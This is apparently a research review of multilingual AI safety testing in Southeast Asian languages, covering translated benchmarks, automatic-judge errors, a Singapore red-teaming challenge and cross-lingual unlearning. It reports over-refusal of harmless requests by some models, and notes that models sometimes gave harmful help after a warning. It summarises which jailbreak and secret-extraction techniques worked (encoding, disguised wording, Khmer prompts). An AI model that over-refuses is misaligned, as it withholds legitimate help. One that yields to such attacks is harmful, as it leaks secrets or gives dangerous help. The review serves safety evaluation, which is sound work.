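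Larger and newer open models face the same trade-off. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests, while more permissive models were easier to attack outside English. Only a few models, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one set of prompts, rarely gave unsafe responses and also rarely refused harmless requests. The study also replaced generic details in prompts with local groups, institutions and events. In a comparison of four models in eight languages, this change made three models safer in most languages but made Apertus-8B, from the model family behind one version of SEA-LION, less safe in all eight.

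### A test that would settle the question

Zhang and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark fully combines native-authored prompts, matching versions in every language and clearly harmful requests. MultiJail falls short on native authorship, and also on clear harmfulness, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 prompts harmless or mostly harmless.

A better test would use two sets of prompts, one written in English by English speakers and the other written in, for example, Khmer by Khmer speakers. Professional translators would translate each set into the other language. If a model were less safe in Khmer on both sets, its safeguards would be weaker in Khmer. If it were less safe in each set's original language, the origin of the prompts would explain much of the difference, and a test with only English originals would be misleading.

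Khmer speakers would grade each response as harmful help, a refusal or a misunderstanding. Ordinary questions on similar subjects would show how well the model understands Khmer, and a harmless version of each harmful prompt would show whether the model refuses too often. The people who write the prompts could also supply romanized and code-mixed versions that match how people type.

The test would also need to be fairly large. If researchers use different prompts in each language and send each prompt once, they need about 430 prompts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe-response rate from 5% to 10%. They would need fewer if they translated the same prompts into every language and sent each one several times.

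Tests should cover the strongest current models and the cheaper versions that many people in the region use. Burmese, Khmer and Javanese are the most urgent languages to test. The low refusal rates in Burmese and Khmer come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the large commercial models may or may not share that weakness.

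## Whether translated tests and automatic judges can be trusted

Most measurements of how safely models behave in languages such as Khmer and Javanese follow a similar procedure. Researchers machine-translate harmful English prompts, collect a model's answers and have an automatic judge grade them. An error at any step can make the model look more or less safe in that language than it is.

| Step | How it can exaggerate the gap with English | How it can hide the gap |
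|---|---|---|
| English prompts | They assume foreign names, laws or products, so the danger is harder to recognize | They leave out harms that exist only locally |
| Translation | It loses the word that would have alerted the model | It makes the request harmless, or too stiff to work as well as everyday speech |
| Model's answer | Researchers count everything except a refusal as unsafe, even nonsense | Garbled or off-topic answers count as safe |
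| Automatic judge | It overlooks refusals | It overlooks harmful content |

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### The joint test in ten languages

The most detailed evidence comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for the government, led the work with counterparts from seven other countries and the European Union. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English and nine other languages.

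The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking (trying to make the model ignore its instructions), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked them. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then graded the same answers, and their verdicts took precedence over the model's.

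On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English, and most scored slightly below it, but on privacy English scored up to 14 points below the best other language.

| Language | Judge and graders disagreed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaking worked more often than in English: 64% against 26% for one model, 33% against 23% for the other |
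| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English, and some Telugu answers made no sense |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | The models resisted about two-thirds of the jailbreaking prompts |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not |
| French | 8.3% | Average safety was within about 1 point of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | Jailbreaking worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29 |
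| Malay | 5% or less | Safeguards were weaker than in English, and some answers drifted into Indonesian |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Safety was similar to English, but few answers were fully in Cantonese |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points within a category |

The results are not strictly comparable across languages because the Cantonese and Farsi tests left out the jailbreaking prompts. Those prompts caused the most disagreement between judge and graders in every other language except English, so the disagreement figure for Cantonese might have been much higher with them.

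The models are also old, since the exercise took place before *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) first appeared in February 2025. Newer models may be safer, and newer judges more accurate, but many researchers still use the same procedure.

### What translation changed

One Malay translation replaced "forge", as in forging someone's handwriting, with the neutral word for "copy". A model that helps with the Malay request has done nothing clearly wrong, but a judge that sees the English original might call the answer unsafe. Another Malay translation changed "Hello" to "Helo" in a request to translate the word from English into Spanish. The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word, so the refusal had nothing to do with safety.

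Native speakers had checked these translations, so tests that rely on machine translation alone probably contain more such faults. The translation software often produced Mandarin instead of Cantonese, and a native speaker had to rewrite much of the text. Some of the Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, keeping any mistakes from the first translation.

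A correctly translated prompt can still be a poor test if it doesn't fit local law or everyday speech. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, but one prompt involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, although people often chat with a model informally. In a later exercise in Singapore, participants trying to extract secrets from apps had more success with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. Translated prompts may therefore understate what an ordinary speaker could obtain.

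The results are also harder to interpret because models often didn't answer in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. For one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of the answers were in English. These tests therefore measure whether a model recognizes a harmful request in Cantonese or Japanese better than they measure whether it can give harmful help in those languages.

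Many answers in Telugu counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. One answer about a man in Yokohama began describing an invented film career, then switched to English to discuss the actress Reese Witherspoon. The Telugu grader noted that the models almost never responded that they didn't understand the language, which would often have been the safest answer.

### What the judge missed

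Japan's institute published the most useful figures on the judge's mistakes. They cover 400 Japanese answers from each model to the prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, the judge recognized | 67 | 150 |

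The automatic judge never marked an answer unacceptable when people had accepted it, but it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. It therefore rated only 10% of the first model's responses unsafe, while people rated 20% unsafe.

The same judge would also have made that model look worse on a test that counts refusals. People found that the model failed to refuse 62% of the prompts, but the judge's labels put the figure at 83%. Whether the judge's errors exaggerate or hide a safety problem depends on what the researchers count.

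If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let *p* be the true unsafe-response rate, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags:

reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests in English and 20% in Japanese. A judge with no false alarms that catches 95% of unsafe answers in English but only 50% in Japanese would flag 9.5% of the English answers and 10% of the Japanese answers, so the 10-point gap would appear as half a point. Dividing the flagged rates by 0.95 and 0.5 respectively recovers the true rates.

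The correction works only if researchers have measured *s* well in that language. Catching 11 of 30 unacceptable answers gives an estimated *s* of 37%, but the true value could plausibly be between 22% and 54%. If this judge rated 2.75% of responses unsafe in a new test, the corrected rate could be between about 5% and 13%.

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. When asked in English about using a brand's spokesperson in a fake advertisement, both models refused. When asked in Telugu, one of them gave step-by-step instructions in English and ended with a short section on ethics, which led the judge to accept the answer. In Farsi, where a refusal often comes after an explanation, the judge detected refusals only at the start of an answer. In Kiswahili, it made the opposite error and found many more refusals than people did.

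### How good other judges are

Other studies report much better results. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that its judge agreed with people on over 92% of 1,280 samples, averaged across ten languages. The judge in the Japanese test agreed with people on whether an answer was acceptable 90% of the time for one model and 95% for the other. But when most answers are safe, a judge can have high agreement with people and still miss many of the unsafe ones.

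Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the people had labelled the first Japanese model's answers at random, each keeping their own rate of "unacceptable" labels, they would have agreed 74% of the time. They actually agreed 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.62. For the second model, kappa is lower, at 0.52, although the raw agreement is higher.

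*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for labelling answers safe or unsafe. Marathi has much less digital text than Japanese, so the amount of text alone does not determine how well a judge performs. The choice of judge, instructions and prompts also matters, and a good result in one test doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Only one person graded the Farsi answers, and only one graded the Telugu answers. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts, which probably made them agree with it more often. Part of the difference between 18.9% in Japanese and 5% or less in Malay may come from how strict each country's graders were.

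Researchers often use automatic judges without checking their accuracy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers from a large archive of language research. Eight never compared their judge with human or other reference labels, including three that used it on low-resource languages. Others checked it only in English. No paper covered a Pacific Island language. Only four were about safety or toxicity, so the survey describes general practice more than safety testing. It also cites a study of 25 languages in which judges were only weakly consistent, with a kappa of about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem.

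### Singapore's 2026 data-leak challenge

Another approach is to have native speakers attack a system directly. In January 2026, IMDA brought more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries to Singapore. Each tried to extract a hidden code from seven simulated apps in English and from versions of the same apps in a regional language. An attack succeeded if the code appeared in the output, so scoring it required no judge.

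IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, reports that a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract the code from an app in English, but got it immediately in Khmer with one simple question.

IMDA's full *Challenge Report* (June 2026) describes the case differently. It refers to 58 attempts, not 58 techniques, and says the participant used the same generic prompt in both languages, whereas the early summary described an elaborate argument in English and a simple query in Khmer. The report also shows that the same Khmer question failed against one hidden code but succeeded when only the code was changed.

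A single case like this proves that the app can leak its secret in Khmer, but it can't establish how much more often it does so than in English, because chance alone would produce some striking contrasts among so many participants. Suppose every app leaks on one attempt in 30, whatever the language. The chance of succeeding at the first attempt in one language is 1/30, and the chance of needing at least 58 attempts in the other is (29/30)⁵⁷, or about 14%. Both would happen in about one pair of tests in 200. With 80 participants and seven apps there are 560 pairs, so two or three would show a contrast this large by luck. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn as they go, but the calculation shows why one selected case is weak evidence of a general gap.

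The results for all participants are more informative:

| Type of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the purpose of the request | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, formality or claims of authority | 38% | 26% |
| Extraction disguised as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

The regional apps were much weaker against unusual spelling and encoding, which supports the idea that how a model splits text into tokens matters. They were stronger against social pressure and about equal against disguised tasks. The regional figures are averages over 14 countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, so they do not show how Khmer or Lao compares. The apps also ran on different models, with each country assigned either Gemma 3 or a version of SEA-LION built on it. IMDA's Darshini Ramiah acknowledged in GovInsider's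 *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that the team could not say for certain which tokens or syntax patterns caused the difference between English and Khmer.

### How few languages the tests reach

Few of the region's languages have any safety tests, so we would know little about most of the region even with a perfect procedure. Published tests cover at least twelve of Southeast Asia's 1,308 indigenous languages, or 0.9%: Burmese, Hmong, Indonesian, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Minangkabau, Sundanese, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Even if broader tests such as Migone's covered another 50, the share would be under 5%. SEA-SafeguardBench, the main regional benchmark, covers six, or about 0.5%. In the Pacific, Māori is a rare example of an indigenous language with any published results.

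The share of people covered is far higher, since the twelve languages include a national language of every Southeast Asian country except East Timor. But some of these languages have had very little testing. The Lao results come from the data-leak challenge, and the best-known Hmong results from machine-translated prompts given to GPT-4 in 2023.

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, according to a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum. The brief suggests three tiers of coverage. Developers would test most fully in high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to cause harm, available resources, and diversity of scripts and language families. A second group would get basic testing. Low-resource languages would get a minimum safety standard and some targeted research. The brief recommends covering more languages when testing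 for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

This is a sensible way to divide limited money, but the brief does not assign languages to tiers or define the floor. Ranking languages by number of speakers would put nearly all of the region's languages in the bottom tier, so what the floor includes matters most for them.

The brief also calls for tests written by native speakers, because translated tests contain unnatural wording and can miss harms that have no English equivalent. It recommends validating automatic judges separately in each language. AILuminate, a large safety benchmark that supplied 400 of the joint test's prompts, covers English, French and Chinese. Its developer, MLCommons, plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Of these, only Malay is indigenous to Southeast Asia, though Tamil is an official language of Singapore.

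At a summit in India in February 2026, AI companies publicly pledged to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. The pledge is part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes as voluntary. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*, companies and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise together.

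Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the pledge in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, but warned that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want independent evaluators, local experts and published results. Their concern is reasonable, since a company could translate an English benchmark into a few more languages and say it had kept its promise.

### A minimum test for a small language

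A community could run a useful first test in its own language with about seven people and 150 prompts, without waiting for a company to do it.

The group would begin with 20 ordinary questions, such as how to treat a mild fever. If the model can't answer most of them sensibly, its safety score would mainly reflect its failure to understand questions, so the group could report that result and stop.

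Otherwise, five speakers from different places and age groups would each write 20 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones on similar subjects, in their usual spelling and mix of languages. The written form can matter. GovInsider describes a test of a Thai bank's staff-benefits chatbot in Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mix of Thai and English. In response to a Thai prompt, the chatbot named specific shares in a way that could be taken as investment advice, although it was meant only to explain benefits.

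The writers would also translate their prompts into English. The group would send every prompt to the model three times in each language, for a total of 900 answers. Two other speakers would grade each answer without seeing the model's name, each other's verdicts or the verdict of an automatic judge. One of the writers would settle disagreements. At a minute per answer, each grader would need about 15 hours.

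Three answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so they provide less information than answers to three different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then:

effective number of prompts = (prompts × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) ρ)

With 100 harmful prompts, three runs and a ρ of 0.7, the effective number is 300 / 2.4, or 125. The 95% margin of error for an unsafe-response rate *p* is then:

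margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 125 )

Repeating each prompt does little for precision. For a rate of 20%, the margin of error is 8 percentage points with one run, 7 with three and still almost 7 with five. Using 300 different prompts would cut it to 4.5 points. The main reason to repeat prompts is to find occasional failures. If a prompt fails one time in ten, three runs have a 27% chance of revealing the failure.

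A test this small can reliably detect only large differences between languages. If the true unsafe-response rates were 10% in English and 30% in the local language, it would detect the difference about 98% of the time. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would do so only about 60% of the time, or somewhat more if the group compared the two versions of each prompt directly. Even if the model gave no unsafe answers in the test, its true rate could still be around 3%.

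The group should keep the harmful prompts private. If they become public, developers may train on them, and later models could score well on the test without being safer in the language.

### Testing the procedure itself

Researchers could measure how much translation and automatic judging distort the results by comparing both with work by native speakers. They might take 300 harmful English prompts and prepare three versions of each in Khmer, Burmese and Javanese: a raw machine translation, the same translation corrected by a native speaker, and a free rewrite in everyday language. The same models would answer all three versions and the English originals. An automatic judge and native speakers who could not see its verdicts would both grade every answer.

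This would give six estimates of each language's gap with English. If all six were within a few points of each other, researchers could trust translated prompts and an automatic judge for those languages and models like the ones tested. If the gap changed with the version of the prompt, translation would be distorting the results, and if it changed with the grader, the automatic judge would be distorting them. Researchers would still need prompts written by native speakers to find local harms that no English prompt mentions.

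Starting with the joint test would take less work, because the institutes already have thousands of answers with human labels. New graders could label the Japanese, Telugu and Malay answers again without seeing the earlier verdicts. If two people disagreed about the Japanese answers nearly as often as the judge and the original graders did, much of the 18.9% disagreement would come from the difficulty of the task, and replacing the judge would not remove it.

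## Whether forgetting in one language reaches the others

A model that has unlearned a fact in English may still recall it in Indonesian or Khmer, just as a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English may still answer them in other languages. In some published experiments, forgetting barely spread beyond the language used for unlearning, but in one it spread almost completely to nine other languages.

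### How a model learns to forget

Most methods train the model on two goals at once. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, write the objective for several languages as:

loss = average over the unlearning languages of ( forget loss + λ × retain loss )

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answers. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at the questions it must still answer, and λ sets the weight of this loss. If a developer unlearns only in English, the average covers only English, and any forgetting in Khmer is a side effect of the English training.

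The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training and is called gradient ascent:

forget loss = log p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer *y* to the question *x*. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the probability down long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the damage spreads to other knowledge. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent with no retain loss and measured how closely a model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match fell from 0.77 to 0.02 on the facts to forget and from 0.76 to 0.02 on the facts to keep. Gradient ascent combined with a retain loss is called gradient difference.

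Negative preference optimization, or NPO, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, eases off as the model forgets:

forget loss = (2/β) log( 1 + (p/q)^β )

As in DPO, q is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives the same answer. With β at 1, NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent when p equals q. The push drops to 18% of that strength when p falls to a tenth of q, and to 2% when p falls to a hundredth. This makes NPO less likely than gradient ascent to ruin the rest of the model.

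DPO itself can also serve as the forget loss, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Xiang and colleagues drew the preferred answers from a pool of 100 such phrases, translated into each language, so that the model would not just memorize one.

### The invented authors of TOFU

Researchers can't easily test forgetting on real facts, because they seldom know what a model learned in pretraining or in which language. Most therefore use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors.

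Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 answers and then try to make it forget some of the authors, often just two, or 1%. They can also train a second model on only the answers about the other authors, to see how a model behaves if it never learned the unwanted facts.

TOFU was written in English, and several teams have translated it. Its main weakness is that models learn its facts through brief fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining may respond differently to unlearning, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge.

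### The first findings

In 2024, Minseok Choi and colleagues found that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, which can leave private information exposed in low-resource languages. Around the same time, Taiming Lu and Philipp Koehn found that falsehoods a model had learned in one language also turned up in its answers in others. Unlearning in English alone left the falsehoods in place and sometimes reinforced them.

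Both teams recommended unlearning in several languages at once. So did Kyomin Hwang and colleagues in 2025, after finding that English-only unlearning can make a model answer in a different language from the question. This can also mislead researchers, because a test that compares the model's answer with a correct answer in Korean, for example, may count a fact as forgotten when the model has given it in English.

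*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes transfer from English in these early studies as limited and inconsistent. The studies used different data and methods, so they could not show which languages forgetting reaches or why.

### Five languages, one at a time

To answer that question, Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into German, Turkish, Russian and Chinese. German shares both its alphabet and its language family with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither.

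The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, used DPO to make it unlearn those about two authors in one language, and then asked about those authors in all five. They repeated the unlearning with five random choices of authors. A classifier checked whether each answer and the correct answer implied each other, and its verdicts matched human readers' verdicts 89% of the time.

The table shows scores out of 100 for questions in the language in which the model had learned the facts.

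| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearning in English | In German | In Turkish | In Russian | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning worked well when it was done in the language in which the model had learned the facts, but it usually did little in any other language. Of the 20 combinations in which the two languages differed, only two cut the score by more than 30 points, and in both the unlearning was in English.

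Sharing a script seems to matter most. Unlearning in English cut scores by 55 points for facts learned in Turkish and 41 for facts learned in German, compared with 10 for Russian and none for Chinese. Turkish is unrelated to English, so common ancestry can't explain why its scores fell more than German's. Language family may still have some effect, since scores for Russian fell a little after unlearning in English or German and scores for Chinese didn't fall. That difference is small compared with how much the results varied with the choice of authors.

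One likely reason for the script effect is that every question names an author. "Basil Mahfouz" is spelled the same in English, German and Turkish, so unlearning in one of these languages directly weakens the link between that spelling and the facts about the author. Russian and Chinese text usually has the name in a different script, which produces different tokens.

Xiang and colleagues also conclude that unlearning spreads further from languages that make up a large share of the pretraining data. The English result supports this: unlearning in English removed 41 points from facts learned in German, while unlearning in German removed only 17 from facts learned in English. Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, was also trained on a great deal of Chinese, but unlearning in Chinese had less effect than unlearning in German on facts learned in English, Russian or Turkish. A large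 share of the data may help unlearning spread only when the two languages also have a script or language family in common.

The complete failure of English unlearning to remove facts learned in Chinese is specific to Qwen. In Google's Gemma 2 (9B), unlearning in English cut the score for facts learned in Chinese from 91 to 49. Scores fell by 60 points for facts learned in Russian, 79 for German and 83 for Turkish. Forgetting spread much further than in Qwen, but the languages ranked in the same order by how much was forgotten. The Gemma figures come from a single run.

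### Facts that a model knows but can't express

After training on the facts in English, Qwen scored only 10 to 15 on questions about them in the other four languages. When Xiang and colleagues asked in German but told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could process the German question and retrieve the fact, but it couldn't put the answer into German. Its low score in German therefore didn't mean there was little to unlearn.

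This helps explain why, in the table, a model that had learned the facts in Turkish lost 55 points on its Turkish score after unlearning in English, even though it had scored only 11 when asked in English. English questions apparently activate the same stored facts as Turkish ones, even when the model can't answer in English. Across all language pairs, unlearning tended to spread further where telling the model to switch languages helped more (correlation 0.50). The team's analysis of the model's layers also suggests that unlearning mostly changes how the model produces answers and leaves much of the stored knowledge intact.

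A wrong answer in a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the fact. Unlearning tests in that language should also include questions that request an answer in English.

### Indonesian and nine other languages

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Aya Expanse (8B) on TOFU in ten languages, including Indonesian, and then had the model unlearn two TOFU authors in one language at a time. They used gradient difference, with and without an added penalty for drifting away from the original model, and NPO.

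Their main measure was the average probability that the model gave to each token of the correct answer. These are results for eight of the ten languages after unlearning in English:

| Language of the question | Before unlearning | Model that never learned the facts | Gradient difference | With drift penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
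| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Farashah and colleagues describe the forgetting as mostly specific to the language of unlearning, which is fair for Hindi and for NPO in general but too strong for Indonesian under the other two methods. With the drift penalty, English unlearning lowered the Indonesian figure from 0.95 to 0.18. Full forgetting would have lowered it to 0.08, so this was 89% of the full drop. With NPO, it was 23%.

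Even when unlearning greatly lowers the probability of a fact, the model may still reveal it. After English unlearning with gradient difference, a model asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born answered Paris in English, but its Indonesian answer was that he grew up in Kuwait City, which reveals the correct place in slightly different words.

The team also used a database of language features to test whether forgetting spreads more between similar languages. Similarity in syntax, which includes word order, was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. Similarity in the set of speech sounds came next, at 0.22 to 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in how much forgetting spreads.

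The team's figures suggest that script matters here too, although the comparison did not include it. Of the ten languages, only English, French and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet. With gradient difference, the probability after unlearning averages 0.29 for the six ordered pairs of these languages and 0.62 for the other 84 ordered pairs of different languages. English and French are also close in other ways, but Indonesian belongs to a different family from both.

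Script and syntax don't fully explain how well forgetting spreads between languages. It spread about as well between English and Korean as between English and Indonesian, although Korean has its own script and a very different word order from English. Japanese and Korean fit the syntax explanation better, since their grammar is similar and forgetting spread well between them in both directions.

Farashah and colleagues suggest that unlearning in a language with less text may affect English more than the reverse. In one of their examples, unlearning with NPO in Indonesian removed an author's birthplace in both languages, while unlearning with it in English left the birthplace available in Indonesian. The NPO averages lean slightly the other way, since English unlearning lowered the Indonesian figure to 0.75 and Indonesian unlearning lowered the English figure only to 0.80.

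### Why stereotypes were easier to remove

The same team got a very different result with stereotypes. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities, into multiple-choice questions. One asks for the nationality of a wealthy person, with the choices South Korean, Liberian, Algerian, Cocos Islander and "Unknown". They trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped answer, and it then chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages.

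Forgetting an author means losing particular facts, whereas the stereotype training teaches the general habit of choosing "Unknown" when the question gives no basis for an answer. This habit may carry over to other languages more easily because it doesn't depend on particular names or words. In a similar case, Li and colleagues found much lower toxicity in 17 languages after training in English.

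The model may also have learned to give neutral answers too broadly. Farashah and colleagues found that it gave them to unrelated questions when there was no penalty for drifting from the original model. They added the penalty and checked that the model could still predict ordinary text, but that check can't show whether the model chooses "Unknown" even when a multiple-choice question has a clear answer.

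### When forgetting spreads too far

Shao and colleagues found that forgetting spread across languages far more than the other teams had found. They built a set of 1,000 facts about events after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, so that the model could not have learned them in pretraining. They paired each fact to forget with a closely related fact to keep. For example, the model might have to forget details of Hurricane Helene but remember the same kind of details about Hurricane Milton. They taught Llama 3.1 (8B) all the facts in ten languages, including Thai, and then trained it to forget half of them in one language.

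After a model unlearned facts with NPO in English alone, its share of correct answers about them, as graded by an automatic judge, fell from 82% to 4% in English and from an average of 77% to 4% in the other nine languages. In those nine languages, unlearning left it less accurate than a model that had never learned the facts, which got 13% right, mostly by plausible guessing.

It also damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep. In English, accuracy on them fell only from 83% to 77%, but in the other languages it fell from 77% to 60%. The retain loss protected knowledge only in the language of the retain examples. Averaged over the ten unlearning languages, NPO also cut the model's accuracy on a general reading test from 81% to 57%, where guessing would give 25%.

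How far unlearning spread still depended on the language in which it was done. With the gradient difference method, unlearning in English reduced the match between the model's Bengali answers and the correct ones to 0.01, but unlearning in Bengali left the match in English at 0.52. A developer who removed a fact only in Bengali could therefore leave it accessible in English.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether they could make the model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the others. None of the six methods could do this. A developer might want this if a court order applied in only one country, although a rule based on the user's location would be simpler.

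### Unlearning in several languages at once

The early studies recommended unlearning in several languages together, and later results support this. In one version of their experiment, Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts in all five languages. Unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered the Chinese score of 100 by only 5 to 8 points, while unlearning in all three together lowered it by 58. That last figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way, and three languages also supply three times as many training examples, which could explain some of the difference. But the result suggests that a developer might make a model forget facts in one language without training in it, by unlearning in enough others.

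Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, found that such forgetting is still incomplete. They taught Llama 3.1 (8B) facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, including Tamil, and unlearned some of the facts in all eight. They also asked the model about the facts in Spanish and Afrikaans, which they had not used for teaching or unlearning.

After NPO was used to make the model forget 1% of the facts, its behaviour distinguished a forgotten fact from a retained one 99% of the time in the eight languages, but only 70% of the time in Spanish and Afrikaans. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of the facts that the model no longer gave in one of the eight languages, it still gave an average of 10% in Spanish or Afrikaans. This figure may be low partly because the model had never learned the facts in those two languages and could give fewer of them even before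 unlearning.

Gaps remained even among the eight languages. When the model was meant to forget 3% of the facts, it still gave 44% of the facts it no longer gave in Tamil when asked in another of the eight. For English, the figure was 17%. English is therefore a better choice than Tamil for a developer who can test in only one language, but either would miss some leaks. The real gaps between scripts may be larger, because the team left people's names in Latin letters in every language.

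Unlearning directly in each language also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Farashah and colleagues measured this as a rise in perplexity, which averaged 0.55 across the ten languages after unlearning in English, 0.82 after Indonesian and 1.44 after Persian. These losses might add up for a developer who unlearned in dozens of languages, although the team tested only one at a time.

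### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, as their results for unlearning in English show:

| Study | Model | Share of facts to forget | What the team measured | Effect in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1% | Match in meaning with the correct answer | Turkish falls from 99 to 44, Chinese stays at 82 |
| Farashah and colleagues | Aya Expanse (8B) | 1% | Probability of the correct answer | Indonesian falls from 0.95 to between 0.18 and 0.75 |
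| Shao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50% | Correct answers, according to a judge | Average of nine languages falls from 77% to 4% |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the amount of forgetting. Removing half of what a model has just learned takes far more training than removing the facts about two authors. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, neighbouring facts were also damaged, which shows that much of the forgetting that spread to other languages was not selective. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the facts to be kept were hardly affected in any language. Shao and colleagues also chose their training settings by the results in the language of unlearning, so nothing in the procedure favoured settings that spared the other languages.

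The unlearning method and its settings also affect how far forgetting spreads. In tests by the same authors, the same model lost most of the facts in Indonesian under one method and few under another. A method's name alone does not predict the result, since forgetting under NPO spread very little in Aya and almost completely in Llama. Farashah and colleagues also used a learning rate four times that of Xiang and colleagues, so each training step changed the weights more.

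Results also differ between models, as they do for Chinese in Qwen and Gemma. Whether a model learned the facts in one language or in all of them seems to matter less. When Qwen had learned them in all five languages, unlearning in English removed 45 points in German, 49 in Turkish, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. These drops are close to those for facts learned in a single language.

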